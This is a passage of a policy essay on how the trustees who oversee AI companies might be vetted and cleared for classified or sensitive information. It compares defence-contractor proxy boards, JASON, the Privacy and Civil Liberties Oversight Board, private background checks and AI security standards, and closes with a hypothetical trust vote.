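A formal duty also doesn't guarantee that directors will follow it. The investor usually nominates the first outside directors, and a director who gets a reputation for being difficult may not get offers from other companies. Verstein cites government audits in which one proxy holder ran a consulting firm that did substantial business with the investor, and another became the company's chief executive at almost six times his pay as a proxy holder. The second arrangement broke the agreement, but he remained a proxy holder after the agency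 found out.

Directors can also become too close to the government. Many are retired officers, intelligence officials or former employees of the agency that approves them. Verstein suggests that officials may trust former colleagues too readily, and that some view the programme as a retirement subsidy. An AI trustee who hoped to join several defence boards later would have a similar reason to keep officials happy.

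The evidence on whether these directors improve security is mixed. About 19% of companies with these agreements received a "commendable" inspection rating in 2014, compared with 17% of defence contractors in 2012. But in a 2011 government report, 1.7% of foreign-influenced companies had poor ratings, compared with 0.7% of others. The comparison cannot isolate the directors' effect, because foreign-owned companies may face greater risks and the government watches them more closely.

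Congress's audit office, the GAO, has been more critical. Its *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) found that agreements at most of the 14 companies it reviewed allowed some risk of foreign control or influence. It recommended that the Pentagon improve the trustees' oversight and protect their independence. *Industrial Security* (2005) concluded that the Pentagon could not ensure that its supervision of such contractors was sufficient. GAO recorded that the Pentagon rejected the 2005 report's recommendations.

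Verstein found directors who served on ten or more boards. In its 2018 paper, the agency proposed refusing most candidates who already sat on more than three other boards and having directors report any new role that would take more than 250 hours a year. Similar rules would help an AI trust notice conflicts and trustees with too little time.

### Vetted advisers and overseers outside companies

Members of JASON, a group of scientists that includes Anthropic trustee Chris Stubbs, hold government clearances but choose new members themselves. The group has studied technical questions for government sponsors since 1960, often using classified information.

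In 2002, the military research agency DARPA wanted JASON to admit members DARPA had picked. JASON refused and lost DARPA's sponsorship, but another Pentagon office became its sponsor. In 2019, the Pentagon decided to end its main contract with the group, and the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons sponsored it instead. JASON kept its independence partly because it had more than one possible sponsor. An AI trust would be in a weaker position if it could get classified access only through the department using its company's models.

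JASON is a less useful model for publishing conclusions. It answers questions that sponsors have agreed to, and a sponsor can keep the answer secret. It also cannot make a sponsor follow its advice.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency created by Congress, is closer to what trustees would need. It has five seats with six-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to the same political party. Its members hold clearances and examine whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and the law.

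In January 2014, the board published an unclassified report on the government's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Three members concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end, while two disagreed with important parts of the report. Congress ended the programme the following year. The board let the public follow the disagreement without publishing everything its members had seen.

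The board's later history shows the risk of relying on fixed terms. In January 2025, the White House removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member, too few to conduct normal business. Two of those removed sued. A district judge ruled for them that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, and it is unclear how the dispute ended. An AI company's trustees have one advantage over the board's members, because the president does not appoint trustees and has no ordinary power to remove them.

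### Clearing a few trustees who report to the rest

A trust could ask two or three members to seek clearances and let the company exclude the others from classified information. The trust would choose who applied, and the government would decide whether to clear them. The University of Michigan's regents have similarly delegated classified matters to a small cleared committee.

The other trustees would not see the investigators' files, and the company's security officer would see only the application form. The government would pay for the investigation, which costs several thousand dollars at the Top Secret level. The company would have to pay for the trustees' time and give them a secure place to read.

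Showing that the trustees had a need to know would be harder. The company could ask the contracting agency to name them in the contract and give them a defined job, such as reviewing serious incidents and checking whether the military had respected limits on the model's use.

The trust should also agree in advance on the questions its cleared members will answer. For example:

- Has anyone used the model outside the limits in the contract?
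- Have managers told the responsible directors about every serious incident?
- Has anyone refused to show you something you asked for?

A fixed list of questions would make it harder for cleared trustees to avoid an awkward subject. Officials would still need to review the answers, because even a "yes" could reveal that a secret operation exists. If they removed anything, the report to the other trustees should be marked as incomplete, as far as the law allows.

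This design could fail if the uncleared trustees deferred to their cleared colleagues, whose evidence they could not check. The danger would be greater if every cleared trustee had a military background, so at least one of them should never have worked in defence or intelligence. Trustees should also be free to report separately, as the privacy board's members did in 2014.

Having few cleared trustees would also make the trust vulnerable to the government. If only two trustees had clearances and an agency suspended one, only one trustee could still see classified information. Clearing a third trustee would help, but it would also give the agency information about one more person's private life.

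### Private checks for company secrets

A private check would be enough for most trustees with access to model weights, details of security weaknesses and unreleased test results. An investigator could confirm a candidate's identity and career, search court and bankruptcy records, and look for business interests, foreign jobs and sources of research funding. The investigator could also interview former colleagues. The candidate would complete a declaration of interests that covers close family, as the disinterest test in the contractor rules does.

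The trustees' independence depends heavily on who receives the vetting results. If the report went to the chief executive, managers would hold embarrassing information about a trustee who might later vote to replace the company's directors. The trust could instead hire its own lawyer to receive the full report. The lawyer would tell the other trustees about relevant risks and give the company only a decision about access.

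Candidates should be able to see and correct their background report. US law requires an employer to get a person's written permission before buying a background report from a screening company, and to give the person a copy before rejecting them because of it. It is less clear how this law applies to an outside trustee, so the trust should promise the same rights in its own rules.

The other trustees would make the final decision, with the candidate taking no part. They could limit the candidate's access instead of rejecting them. For example, a trustee whose university laboratory received money from a competitor might join discussions about elections and budgets but not see details of an unreleased model.

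A basic records search is cheap, while a thorough international investigation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A company of Anthropic's size could easily afford the thorough version for a group of five. The greater harm would be to the candidates' privacy, especially if the file leaked, so the lawyer should delete most of the file once the trustees have decided.

Private investigators also lack access to intelligence records, cannot compel anyone to talk, and may be lenient with a candidate their client clearly wants. A check before appointment would miss conflicts that began later, such as the proxy holder's promotion to chief executive. An annual declaration and a fresh investigation every few years would catch some of these, but a trustee determined to hide a payment might still succeed.

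### What AI security standards ask for

AI security standards focus more on employees who can access model weights than on trustees. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its measures against insider threats include background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them.

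An outside trustee would rarely meet this description. Yet the code also asks companies to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or a suitable independent body, and to give that group enough information to do the work. A company could therefore follow the code by sending sensitive risk reports to people the background-check measure does not cover.

RAND took a similar approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels describe the attackers a company could probably stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Insider threats first appear at level 3, alongside criminal groups. RAND recommends insider-threat programmes and also advises companies to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. A company following this advice would deny trustees access to the weights instead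 of investigating them as if they needed it.

Companies' own rules may also leave gaps. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for a new model under a standard it calls ASL-3. They were meant to stop basic insider threats, but not sophisticated insiders or those working for a foreign state. A company could therefore fully meet the standard and still be unprepared for a trustee under foreign control, the danger that vetting is meant to address.

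The general information security standard ISO 27001 calls for background checks on "personnel" in proportion to the sensitivity of the information they will see, and its companion guidance includes members of an organisation's governing body in that term. The standard would probably cover directors of the OpenAI Foundation if the foundation itself applied it. It is less clear whether it would cover Anthropic's trustees, because they are outside the company's governing body.

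The simplest improvement would be to base the checks in AI standards on access to sensitive information instead of employment. A trustee who received details of an unfixed security weakness would then need the same checks as an employee who did, while a trustee who received only public reports would need no extra vetting.

### Government vetting with protected seats

A more ambitious design would have the government vet every trustee but limit its power over them. Trustees would serve fixed terms, officials would give written reasons for refusing or withdrawing access, and an independent panel would hear appeals. The government would make the first decision after seeing the trustee's file, which the panel would see only if the trustee appealed.

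The protections would have to cover an agency's decision that a trustee no longer needs access, as well as a formal revocation. The trustee should receive reasons for that decision too, because officials could otherwise use it to exclude a critic quietly. If the reasons were classified, the trustee would need at least an unclassified summary and a cleared lawyer who could read the rest.

Other countries already have outside review, but its power is limited. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel can consider the case of someone who has lost a clearance and has no internal appeals left. It makes a recommendation, and the head of the department decides whether to accept it. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the government did not have to follow a review committee's recommendation to grant a clearance.

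A binding appeal in the United States would probably require a new law, and the government might argue that the law interfered with the president's constitutional powers. A company could negotiate a contract that requires written reasons and a review, but this would be weaker protection. The Code of Federal Regulations expressly preserves an agency head's authority to limit or revoke access at foreign-influenced contractors, and an agency would be unlikely to give up that authority for an AI company.

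Even without a new law, officials could make their decisions less dependent on one person. Verstein describes how the Justice Department changed the selection of corporate monitors, the outsiders who check whether a company keeps its promises after breaking the law. Some prosecutors had chosen their friends for these lucrative jobs, and after complaints the department required committees to consider the candidates and a senior office to approve them. A committee that included officials from outside the Pentagon could consider AI trustees in the same way. This would matter because DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to GAO, so a candidate it rejected could not easily turn to another agency.

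Fixed terms would have to be longer than the one year that Anthropic's trustees now serve, because an appeal could easily last longer than that and the trustee might win it only after leaving. A five-year term, the typical length of the agreements at foreign-owned contractors, would leave more time. The trustees' terms could start in different years so that no single set of decisions by officials shaped the whole trust.

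Making trustees harder to remove would also protect bad ones. Interviewees told Verstein about a former senior officer on one board who could not use a laptop, and another whose private jargon only his assistant could translate. Their companies could do little about either. A trust should therefore let a large majority of its members remove someone for serious neglect or misconduct, without letting the government or the company's managers start the process.

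This would be the most expensive and intrusive option. It would need a standing panel and possibly an act of Congress, and every trustee would have to disclose details of their private life to the government, even those with no use for classified information. It would make most sense for a body whose members all regularly needed such information, such as the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee if it reviewed military releases. Anthropic's trust could get most of the benefit by getting security clearances for only a few members.

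### A worked example

In a hypothetical trust like Anthropic's, two of the five members, a retired general and a physicist, hold clearances. A former judge and an AI researcher are US citizens without clearances, and the fifth member is a Danish economist. All five have passed a private check, and the company has excluded the three uncleared members from classified information. Those three could still replace a director, because doing so takes only three votes.

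The company's model summarises intercepted messages on a military network, under a contract that forbids mass surveillance of Americans. An engineer with a security clearance warns that analysts are using it on messages from large numbers of Americans. Officials reply that every use was lawful. The company's managers want to renew the contract, and the trust must decide whether to replace a director who supports them.

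The general and the physicist read the records. The general thinks the military has respected the contract, but the physicist disagrees. Both find that managers never passed the engineer's warning to the board's safety committee, even though one member had the necessary clearance. Officials remove the details of the messages from their report but leave both conclusions.

The uncleared trustees cannot judge who is right about the surveillance, but they can judge whether managers should have withheld a warning from the safety committee and whether the director knew about it. They can also read unclassified company records, such as test results showing how often the military version refuses requests. A lawyer may need to check the technical records for export restrictions before the economist reads them.

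Officials might also worry that the economist, as a foreign national, could affect a classified contract by voting to replace a director. The contractor rules let them use measures such as special board resolutions to address foreign influence that does not come from ownership, so the trust might agree that she will abstain from votes about classified work. Her abstention would give the cleared trustees much more power.

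| Votes of the two cleared trustees | Extra votes needed if all five vote | Extra votes needed if the economist abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Both want to replace the director | One of the other three | One of the other two |
| They disagree | Two of the other three | Both of the other two |
| Neither wants to replace the director | All of the other three | Impossible |

The three uncleared trustees could outvote their two cleared colleagues, the general and the physicist, but if the economist abstained, those two could together block any change. The trust might therefore have her abstain only from votes on the contract and let her vote on whether a director had concealed information, if the agency accepted the distinction. The agency might also object to the judge and the researcher voting, because the company had to state that excluded trustees could not harm its classified contracts.

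Suppose the economist does abstain, the general opposes replacing the director, and the other three support it. The motion passes three to one. But if the Pentagon had suspended the physicist's clearance the day before, the result would depend on the trust's rules. If she needed a clearance to keep her seat, only the judge and the researcher could vote for the change, and it would fail. If she kept her seat, she could still vote using what she had already learned, although she could not read anything new or reveal the secrets to her colleagues. An appeal might restore her clearance months later, so only a rule protecting her seat would let her vote in time.
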